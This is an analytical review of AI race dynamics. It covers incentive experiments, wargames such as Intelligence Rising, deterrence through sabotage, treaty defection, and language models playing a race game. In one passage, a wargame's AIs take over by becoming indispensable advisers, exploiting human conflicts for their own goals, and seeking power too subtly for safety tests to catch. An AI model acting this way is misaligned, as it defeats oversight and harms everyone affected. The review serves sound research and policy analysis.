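Leaders don't try harder in every experiment. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), they invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the results gave only limited support to the theory of patent races.

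These results don't contradict the AI race experiment as much as they seem to. In a patent race, a player who is behind pays for her effort whether or not she catches up, so giving up saves her money. In the AI race game, a player who gives up on the prize can play Unsafe for free. Real developers who are behind probably face both situations. More computing power costs them billions, while skipping a month of testing saves money. They might therefore both spend less than the leader and be more careless.

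Experiments on contests test risk-taking more directly. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018), players could take a gamble that might raise their performance or ruin it. Each contest had two or eight players, and the best performance either always won or was only more likely to win. Players were especially likely to take risks when there were eight of them and the best performance always won. Similarly, in the mathematical models, extra competitors often increase the danger, and cutting safety is more tempting when a small advantage decides the race.

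People behave somewhat similarly outside the laboratory. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, studied bench-press competitions, where lifters decide how much weight to attempt. Pressure from rivals made lifters attempt heavier weights on average, though responses varied. Weightlifters have much more at stake than someone playing for £2. But lifters and players in the AI race game mostly harm their own chances when they fail, unlike a company that releases a dangerous AI.

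### No rival and no victims

Every participant in the AI race experiment had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but kept the competition the same, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competing.

A version of the experiment in which each player runs her company alone and gets the prize regardless would help show how much competition contributes to Unsafe choices. At a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe move would gain her a point or two but lose her about 7 on average, so a player who wanted money would always choose Safe. Competition would explain very little of the 56% rate of Unsafe choices in the actual experiment if people playing alone still chose Unsafe 50% of the time, but most of it if they did so 10% of the time.

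People might well gamble even without a rival. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss had participants decide when to stop a project that lost money on average, and varied how participants were paid. Participants took risks in every treatment, and contest pay may have displaced an existing taste for gambling. The experiment by Aghion and colleagues is better evidence that competition itself changes behaviour, because it varied competition, but its players risked only money spent on research and couldn't cause an accident.

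The AI race experiment also limits the harm from a setback to the winner who caused it, whereas many people worry about AI accidents that would hurt everyone. If a setback to either player instead wiped out both players' earnings from the race, there would still be an incentive to play Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player facing an always-Unsafe rival would earn about 2 points on average by playing carefully and about 11 by always playing Unsafe too, even though the danger to both would be greater. Sharing the risk may still change what people do, since someone willing to gamble with her own £2 might hesitate to put a stranger's money at risk.

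*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that share a danger. The laboratories choose how fast to race but not how much safety work to do. When a rule makes every laboratory spend 25% of its resources on safety, racing laboratories raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, the highest the rule allows. Risk still falls, to about 54%, but by less than if they hadn't sped up. When safety work becomes more effective, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

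Teams in Intelligence Rising could respond like this because they divided their research capacity between speed and caution, whereas players in the paid experiment had one button that controlled both. The facilitators' account of Intelligence Rising doesn't cover whether teams that did more safety research also became bolder.

### Where the role-play and the experiment agree

In both games, people's general attitudes did not reliably predict whether they would take risks in a race. Participants who chose cautious gambles played Unsafe about as often as the others. Many players of Intelligence Rising came from groups that worry about AI risk, but those in charge of a finished system deployed it anyway. The first finding compares individuals, while the second describes teams in which almost everyone may have been worried. But both suggest that putting careful people in charge of AI companies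 wouldn't be enough to make a race safe.

Both also suggest that people respond to what they can see a rival doing. Companies in Intelligence Rising raced when research was public, and participants in the experiment were more likely to choose Unsafe after watching a rival do so. Neither study tested whether seeing this information made the difference, which would require showing it to some players and hiding it from others. The experiment offers a hopeful reading, because players who answered a rival's Unsafe move with their own also played more safely in response to Safe moves.

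Players showed some caution in both games. Participants in the paid experiment chose Safe in more than 40% of rounds, and someone championed safety in nearly every session of Intelligence Rising. But these champions couldn't get a team to hold back a finished system. The paid experiment has no equivalent decision, because its players never knew which round would be the last and the software automatically made the random draw for a setback. Letting the winner give up 30 of her 100 points to halve the chance of a setback would add such a decision. It would show whether strangers playing for a few pounds are any more willing to wait than the teams in Intelligence Rising.

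## Secrecy, theft and attacks on the leader

Besides racing, players of Intelligence Rising spied on rivals from the first turn, stole their AI systems in the last, and in quite a few games attacked the leader just before it could deploy. Some researchers hope that fear of such attacks would stop real countries from racing. The games offer some evidence that countries would attack a leader, but almost none that fear of attack would stop them from racing.

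### Spying from the first turn

Early in the game, teams used their cyber power mostly to steal or sabotage research. Companies did this too, though less than governments. Players also used older methods, such as bribing Chinese citizens at Western AI companies to reveal what they were working on.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of research secrets or model weights among the most common events in all their games. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.) Frequent theft isn't surprising if teams get several attempts. In an invented example where each break-in has a one in three chance of success, a rival that tries once in each of four turns has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Under any rule like this, the defender has to stop every attempt to prevent a theft.

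When a team kept its research secret, its chance of winning often depended on whether a rival could hack it. The US government and Microsoft might, for example, jointly attack a hidden Tencent project. American companies hid their actions from their own government much more often than Chinese companies did. They often resisted developing weapons that choose their own targets, then did the research secretly in return for favours from the US government. In most games, teams criticised others' ethics in public while acting underhandedly in private, sometimes breaking a treaty.

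The rules allow all this but don't require it. A team could spend every action on lobbying and education. Still, players who see a score labelled "cyber power" will probably think about how to use it.

### Stealing the winning system

Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The limit of two policy actions per turn may help explain this, because a side losing the research race can use its actions for hacking instead. Thieves sometimes succeeded even when the leading company and its government had pooled their cyber power in defence.

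Theft mattered most in the final turn, when the victim had no time to recover. Players who thought they had won learned that a rival now had the same technology. This discovery sometimes led to cyber or military attacks and sometimes to negotiations. In other games nobody responded, and both sides deployed the technology.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this kind of ending "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Several companies may also finish together without a theft, after one of them publishes a breakthrough. The facilitator causes some of these endings by announcing that somebody outside the game has made a breakthrough.

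One unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone, so each theft makes a good ending less likely by adding another system that must pass its own safety roll. For example, if each system is safe with probability 0.7, the probability that three are all safe is 0.34, so two thefts would roughly halve everyone's chances.

But separate rolls make less sense for stolen systems than for systems that teams develop independently. If three teams run identical copies, they share the same flaws, so the chance that all three are safe should be closer to 0.7. However, a thief may not understand the victim's precautions, or may remove them to save time. The rule accounts for this danger but not for the shared flaws, so it probably exaggerates the harm from pure copying.

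### Why the side that is behind attacks

In a typical late attack, China's players learned from Alphabet's published research or from spying that the company was close to radically transformative AI. China and Tencent then launched a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal the result. American teams did the same when they were behind.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the trailing side feels justified because the winner may gain permanent power over everyone else. A government outside the winner's alliance would see the rival's success as a threat to its survival. The leader can promise restraint, for example by agreeing to let other countries build their own advanced AI later. But it would have to keep this promise after deployment, when nobody could punish it for breaking it. To make the promise believable, the two countries would have to build limits into the AI and inspect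 each other's most sensitive work, which would take more cooperation than rivals have ever managed on such technology.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the promise matters. Suppose a government values keeping its independence at 100, living under its rival's control at 20 and a catastrophe at 0, and the rival's AI has a 70% chance of being safe. If the government is sure the rival will break its promise to respect that independence, waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. An attack is equally likely to restore the balance, which is worth 60, or start a ruinous war, which is worth 0. Attacking is therefore worth 30, so the government attacks. If it thought the rival had a 50% chance of keeping its promise, waiting would be worth 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 42, and it would wait.

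Making the AI safer doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the rival's AI were certain to be safe but its promise were still worthless, waiting would be worth 20, which is less than 30. Similarly, the facilitators often saw teams do excellent safety work and still get a bad ending because the side that was behind started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's values forever.

Recklessness could provoke an attack too. When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, China's players sometimes responded with force.

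According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It generally made safe deployment less likely, because the world lost data centres, researchers and safety research in the fighting, and anyone who still had a working project had a strong reason to hurry. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Conflict may not have caused every bad ending that followed it, since players are more likely to attack when a game is already going badly, but losing safety research is unlikely to have helped.

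The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but the experience made them more willing to accept China winning the race, especially under an agreement that let Western countries keep their autonomy.

### Visible armies and hidden hackers

The facilitators also noticed that building up military power was less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while a team can often build cyber power secretly. A government that can't see its rival's forces may overestimate them, as the US Air Force did with the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. It may also underestimate them, and a team that makes this mistake in a game can lose its best model in the last turn.

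Players also seemed to feel that using cyber power broke fewer norms than military force. This would make hacking more common even if everyone could see who was capable of it, so publishing each team's cyber power would help only if secrecy is the main problem. Nobody tested the facilitators' observation by varying the visibility of either kind of power.

### Taiwan and a missile strike

Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it often comes up in their games but "is not determinative". But they report that in around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan because it needed computing power, and seized the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. The invasion set American and other Western companies back significantly, and sometimes helped China if its players could restart production.

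Both statements can be true if the invasion delayed the race but didn't decide who won. The facilitators say that losing chip supplies tends to slow AI progress without stopping it. Even so, "not determinative" seems a very mild description of an invasion that would be a world crisis whoever won the race.

Changes to the rules may have made Taiwan more important over time by giving players more reason to fight over chips. The designers first represented the concentration of AI research mainly through talent, which players cannot capture by occupying a factory. They later included computing power in research capacity, and eventually added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

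Facilitators also influence whether a crisis develops. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who ran the game, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may be right about how Beijing would react, but the link between the export ban and an invasion came from his judgement.

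In one game of the AI Futures Project's exercise, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, with a Chinese government that considered both American dominance and the risk of human extinction unacceptable. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and wasn't worried, and it couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposals.

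The strikes made Taiwan much more valuable. Suppose Taiwan's factories add 4% to the world's stock of AI chips each month (an invented figure). If missiles destroy three quarters of the stock, one month's production equals 16% of what is left. Whoever controls the factories can then rebuild faster than anyone else. The AIs still beat the human players easily, despite the loss of so much hardware.

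### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack can be stabilising. A country that races to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps dominate them. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a country that expects sabotage has little reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it.

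The sabotage would start quietly. Hackers or bribed employees could corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that weren't enough, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, then threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground can take three to five times as long.

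They point out that training runs are unpredictable, so the victim of a subtle attack may not notice it. Such an attack can slow a project down, but a victim who blames bad luck won't learn that racing is dangerous. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to accept inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper, similarly concludes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

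The historical examples fit the theory imperfectly. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side would have attacked a weaker one that was catching up, but no attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm did sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be much more dangerous for the attacker.

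In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat is not credible. They say neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates acceptable progress from an emergency. A country that reached superintelligence quickly enough might also be able to block the attack. They fear that each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

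The first objection is strongest against bombing, but Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on hacking and insiders, and a single bribed engineer could do a lot of damage. However, according to *Against racing to AGI*, AI could improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes infeasible, which would leave only the more violent options.

Much of the dispute is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would allow one country to dominate. If he is right, neither side would face a last chance to attack. But he admits that leaders might act because they mistakenly believe the advantage will come suddenly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a preventive war is doubtful because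 policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

Mazarr also argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither could gain by striking first. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, because even a rumour of fortification could make a rival think that a bid for dominance had begun.

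### What the exercises say about deterrence

Intelligence Rising supports half of the theory. Players who were behind did attack, as the theory predicts. It also predicts that the threat of attack will deter leaders from going all the way to the most advanced AI, but most games ran until somebody reached it.

The game isn't a fair test of MAIM. Teams hid their cyber power and nobody announced what would trigger an attack, so leaders may not have known how much danger they were in. The game also makes attacking easier than the critics expect. It has a fixed technology tree with a top level, so a team that knows what its rival is researching can see when the rival is one step from winning. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, real governments will never get such a clear signal.

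In RAND's Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage was linked to aggressive advice, which fits the idea that fear of permanent defeat drives preventive action. But nobody played China, so the exercise could not show whether China would be deterred or retaliate. In Robot Insurgency, also from RAND, Smith and colleagues saw confusion over who was to blame for a deadly cyberattack. Sabotage of an AI project could cause similar confusion, though a failed training run is far less provocative.

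No public exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the threat of sabotage deters a race. A direct test would need people playing both the United States and China. In half the games, each side would know that the other could disable its AI project, and in the rest neither could. If MAIM works, fewer teams in the first half should try for superintelligence. A similar exercise may exist in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials from several departments began meeting in 2022 to plan for AGI, and that they played out how a race between the two countries might unfold. The details are classified, and he wouldn't say how the exercises ended.

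### Which hostile moves appear elsewhere

Efforts to hold back a rival are the most robust of these behaviours, appearing in both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures game. Some of RAND's players also recommended measures to counter China's progress, although recommending a measure is much easier than dealing with the response. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the two countries sabotage each other, but that follows from the payoffs its author chose. Fighting over chips also has some support from two designs. In the AI Futures game, Taiwan became crucial after the missile strikes.

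The evidence for stolen weights, secret research and several winners at once comes almost entirely from Intelligence Rising. Most of the other designs gave players no chance to do these things. In the paid experiment, for example, the software showed both players every move, so nobody could hide progress or steal it, and we can't infer from the lack of theft whether people would steal. The separate safety rolls that make several winners so dangerous are a rule of one game, not a choice players made.

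## Agreements, nationalisation and defection

Players of Intelligence Rising cooperated readily with teams from their own country and much less with the other side. Only a few of the 43 games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one party usually cheated.

### Blocs that nobody ordered

The facilitators introduce the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company as separate teams, but their players spend most of their turns at the same table, planning together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as effectively one actor. The US government's players usually spend the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join forces with them. They often have to offer something in return, such as lighter regulation, because the companies' research capacity and spare cash grow to match or exceed the government's.

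By the middle of the game, teams from the same country have often set up joint organisations. Some coordinate safety research across the industry, and others are public-private partnerships, in which a government and a company develop AI together. Towards the end, governments often try to take more control. For example, China might nationalise Tencent, while the US government buys a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

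Full nationalisation is much easier for the China team, partly because of how facilitators handle it. When the US team tries it, the facilitator typically requires an extra check representing opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power representing the company's lawsuit. This difference in treatment probably reflects the two political systems fairly, but it comes from the facilitators rather than the players.

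The form of control affects who decides whether to deploy radically transformative AI. In American partnerships between government and company, the company often makes that decision, while the government protects it. A US president who signs a treaty may therefore be promising something only the company can deliver. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation combined with international agreements gives teams the best chance of meeting their victory conditions. But this happened in only a few games, and secret cheating could still ruin those.

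Nationalisation can also alarm the other side. In one of the paper's examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

### Why treaties came late

Races between the two countries often led to negotiations when one side was about to finish. With so little time, the players usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did sign a hurried agreement, a team often broke it, and the session ended in cyberattacks or fighting.

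Officials in RAND's European exercises had a similar problem. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials needed international cooperation to deal with AI models that cross borders, but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The report recommends multilateral arrangements that governments can activate quickly.

The European officials had to respond to a crisis that had already started, so they could hardly have begun earlier. Players of Intelligence Rising could have, because a four-turn game covers eight years. Their late start probably had more to do with priorities, since a team has only two policy actions to divide between a treaty and everything else.

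American elections made agreements harder to sustain. In the turns before an election, the US players sometimes used their actions only to help their party win. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the players often abandoned the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. The facilitators noticed that players portrayed Republican and Democratic presidents very differently. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so this difference may partly reflect their views of Republicans. But any treaty that takes several years has to survive a change of government, whichever party wins.

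### The defection check

Once the US and China have agreed a treaty and the companies have backed it, the facilitator can use an optional rule called the defection check. The facilitator first tells the players roughly how hard it would be to cheat, which is harder the more effort the parties have put into checking that the others are keeping their promises. Each party then says in secret whether it will comply or try to defect.

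Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity tries to cheat on an agreement. In the paper's example of duplicity, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly does the forbidden research. Breaking the promise is most valuable when everyone else keeps it, because the cheat is then the only one advancing.

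A treaty can have at least one defector even if each party usually complies. If four parties each comply 84% of the time, independently of one another, about half of all treaties will have a defector. With only two parties, both would comply 71% of the time. That may be one reason nationalisation helps, since it leaves fewer parties that can cheat. However, a single capable defector can be enough to restart the race.

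Most of these treaties were probably also easy to break. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players rarely made it a priority to audit the companies' laboratories. The frequent cheating therefore tells us little about how players would treat an agreement with strict inspections. The paper doesn't report whether teams cheated less when verification was stronger, and no public exercise appears to have tested it. A facilitator could do so by giving every group the same treaty, then telling half of them that inspectors catch 20% of cheats and the other half that they catch 80%. (Asking players whether they want to defect may also put the idea in their heads.)

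### What went better

According to the facilitators, games had the best prospects when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time and eventually signed a treaty with strict verification for both states and companies. Sharing research and coordinating safety work also helped.

The facilitators came to believe that a good ending often requires a guarantee that the losing side will keep its autonomy and values. Such a promise is hard to believe, as the previous section explained, and the two sides would also struggle to agree on what it means. If China won and didn't let Western countries build their own advanced AI, those countries would depend on systems designed to follow the Chinese government's principles, including censorship and close oversight of citizens. A promise to leave everyone alone would also require Russia to stop trying to annex parts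 of Ukraine and China to give up its claim to Taiwan.

Pausing before anyone had finished the most advanced AI also helped, because it gave players time to check that their AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pauses often prevented catastrophe, but that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

It isn't clear how much the pauses themselves improved outcomes. Players who recognised the danger early and trusted each other were more likely to agree to one, and they might have been careful anyway. The rules also give players better odds on the final roll if they do safety research, so a pause used for that research is almost bound to help.

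### Why teams paused early but never at the end

These pauses are consistent with the finding that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Pausing early is a different decision from delaying deployment later, and a team could sensibly do only the first.

In an example with invented numbers, two evenly matched teams would build safe AI 60% of the time if they raced and 90% of the time if they both paused first. Each team values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Early on, neither knows which will win, so a safe ending is worth 60 to each on average. Racing is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 and pausing is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, so both want the pause.

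Now one team has finished. If it deploys immediately, it gets 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it waits and its rival catches up, the race is even again and waiting is worth only 54. The team deploys, although neither its values nor the danger has changed.

In this example, either of two treaty guarantees would be enough to persuade the leading team to wait, provided the team believed it. If the treaty guaranteed that the team would stay first throughout the pause, waiting would be worth 90. If it instead guaranteed the loser's autonomy, raising the value of losing from 20 to 60, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. So a guarantee that seems to protect only the loser can also make the leader more careful.

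### Two games with opposite endings

The AI Futures Project has run variants of its exercise in which one government is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. In one variant, this was the US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and people easily kept control.

In the game with the missile strikes on data centres, the Chinese government was the cautious one, but it couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won. They were so persuasive that everyone with power needed AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between people to advance their own goals. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for blatant misbehaviour, and this AI sought power in less obvious ways.

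A player in both games explains the difference by what each side could expect without an agreement. The United States had more computing power, so it would probably win the race, though with some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so it had reason to accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed an agreement, it had no such leverage, and its trading partners were afraid to oppose the United States.

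The following table illustrates this argument with invented numbers. Each country values dominating at 100, an equal share at 70, its rival's dominance at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. Without a deal, the United States wins the race 90% of the time. With one, the two countries share the benefits, and the AI is safe 95% of the time.

| Country and its estimate of the danger | Value without a deal | Value with a deal |
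|---|---|---|
| United States, if it thinks a race has a 70% chance of producing safe AI | 64 | 67 |
| United States, if it thinks the chance is 95% | 86 | 67 |
| China, if it thinks the chance is 70% | 13 | 67 |
| China, if it thinks the chance is 95% | 18 | 67 |

In this example, China wants the deal whether or not it is worried about safety. The United States wants it only if it is worried, and even then gains very little, so a treaty depends on persuading Washington that AI is dangerous.

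The results of formal models of the two countries also depend on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, repeated play makes competition worse, even though repetition often helps people cooperate. But cooperation can become possible when the model includes catastrophic risks that both countries share. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, though an American official who thinks racing is 95% safe would presumably disagree.

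China might have done better by playing differently. One of the organisers thought its players should have pushed harder for a deal early on, although the game's late starting point left them little time. China could also have offered the United States much more than half the benefits, because in the table a share worth 20 would still leave China better off than no deal.

These were single games in which the organisers assigned the attitudes that mattered most, so they can't show how likely either government is to become so cautious. The games may also have differed in more than the cautious country. The AI's goals are drawn at random, so the AI may have been more dangerous in one game than in the other. The bargaining argument is more convincing than the two results because it doesn't depend on chance.

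### The plan behind the pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario similar to its first variant. *AI 2040* describes an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. The project assumes that the US government makes good decisions, but tries to have other countries act as they really would. Although the scenario isn't the result of a game, it describes in much more detail than the exercises do how two countries that distrust each other could check for cheating.

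In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes how the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. It also estimates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them for a secret military project, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

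The scenario estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of victory. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the treaty would have slowed America down. But the treaty slows America down whether or not China cheats, so a secret project would have to bring some further benefit. If inspectors found it, China could lose the treaty and return to a race it was losing.

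A commenter on the LessWrong announcement raises a problem that seems harder. If researchers discover how to build superintelligence with very little computing power, each government could do so in secret, and counting chips would no longer reveal who was cheating. The treaty would then survive only if both governments were frightened enough of the technology to leave it alone.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that good inspections don't settle who stays ahead. The plan would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be most likely to refuse. A treaty that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection also applies to the first game, where the organisers' instructions made the US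 government willing to give something up for a deal. Predd and colleagues found that RAND's players, who had no such instructions, disagreed about whether to give up part of the American lead.

### How long a pause can last

A pause may become harder to maintain even if neither government changes its mind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to stop advancing. Either can secretly continue, and either can monitor the other at a cost. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

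Computing power keeps growing during the pause in this model, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if the countries match each other's safety research and can verify it, while halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

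Nineteen months is far shorter than the ten years in *AI 2040*, but the figures measure different things. The first is how long monitoring remains worthwhile, and the second is how long a secret project would take to win. The plan's joint control of new chips is also meant to prevent the growth in hidden computing power that creates Gan's time limit. Still, Alexander agrees that time is limited. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and better chips and algorithms would in time let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

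According to Gan, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower progresses partly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it catches up. This could make a pause easier to accept for a leader that fears losing its place. In the earlier example, a team with a finished system refused to wait because it expected its rival to draw level.

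### Promises with penalties

Developers may break a safety agreement even if they expect to be caught, if there is no penalty for doing so. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies penalties in a race between developers who choose between safe and unsafe work. Developers can sign a binding promise to work safely or remain free to do either. Other developers or an institution can penalise only those who sign and then break their promise.

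Han and colleagues found that requiring every developer to work safely lowers earnings in some races, but developers in those races can decline to sign a voluntary agreement. In races where everyone would gain from safety but careless developers would otherwise take over, the promise offers some protection against being undercut. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this line of research, reports that penalties tied to a promise greatly reduce unsafe work in these races without restricting the others.

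The model's solution would be harder to apply to the treaties in Intelligence Rising. Microsoft's secret research carries no penalty until somebody discovers it, and no institution can force the United States or China to pay a fine.

The payoffs in the paid experiment show that the fine needed to deter cheating depends on how often it is detected. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who breaks an agreement to play Safe with a single Unsafe move against an always-Safe rival earns about 103 points instead of 59, a gain of about 44. A fine of 45 would deter her if she were certain to pay it. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 88 points, which is more than an honest player earns in the whole race. Similarly, countries with weak inspections would need penalties so large that they might refuse to sign an agreement, or might not believe the penalties would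 be enforced.

No paid AI race experiment, including the one by Fernández Domingos and Han, appears to have let players talk, make promises or punish each other. These features would be fairly easy to add. Some pairs could exchange non-binding promises to play Safe, while others also put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke their promise. Comparing both groups with pairs who couldn't communicate would show whether people keep a promise for its own sake or only when breaking it costs them money.

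## Language models as players

Fernández Domingos and Han had to recruit and pay hundreds of volunteers for their race. A language model can play the same race thousands of times for much less money, and a researcher can go back to any round and change a single word. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, argues that models could produce data on crises that would otherwise take decades of history or very expensive experiments. He adds that researchers must first learn where models reason like people and where they don't.

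More runs can't satisfy that condition. If a model chooses Unsafe 17% of the time and people choose it 56% of the time, a million runs will only measure the 17% more precisely.

### Seven models in the paid race

Pham and colleagues put seven models into the paid race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human volunteers' 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. A researcher who used only one model might therefore reach a different conclusion about how careful competing companies are, depending on which model it was.

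A model can come close to the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues used a program to group 760 players' histories by both sides' moves and the gap between the sides in the first five rounds. The program found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Three mostly Safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano's average was the closest to the human one, but more than half of its histories fitted none of the eleven patterns.

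This comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human sample contains 340 different people, while the 60 histories from Claude Opus 5 are more like one person playing against herself 30 times. A mixture of all seven models would be more varied. But a simulation that uses one model for every company will have the narrow range that Pham and colleagues found.

The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk of a setback. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe. The human figures exclude the first round, and the top row shows the evolutionary model's prediction at its main settings.

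| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it also stayed Safe at the middle level. These choices earn the most for two identical players who can only choose between always Safe and always Unsafe. Claude Opus 5 seems to have played the game better than the volunteers, who hardly responded to the risk, which makes it a worse stand-in for them.

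Experiments with language models don't settle whether falling behind makes players reckless. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When it was prompted to enjoy risk, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, a problem that also affects the human data. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

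Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Changing a model's assigned character from the most cautious to the most daring raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's taste for risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played. If a researcher tells a model to play an aggressive chief executive and the company then races, the result mostly reflects the instruction.

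### Knowing the rules but losing track of the game

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the race, but they ran this audit on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. It is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and much weaker than the best current ones. The audit asked for facts and calculations instead of moves:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
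| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

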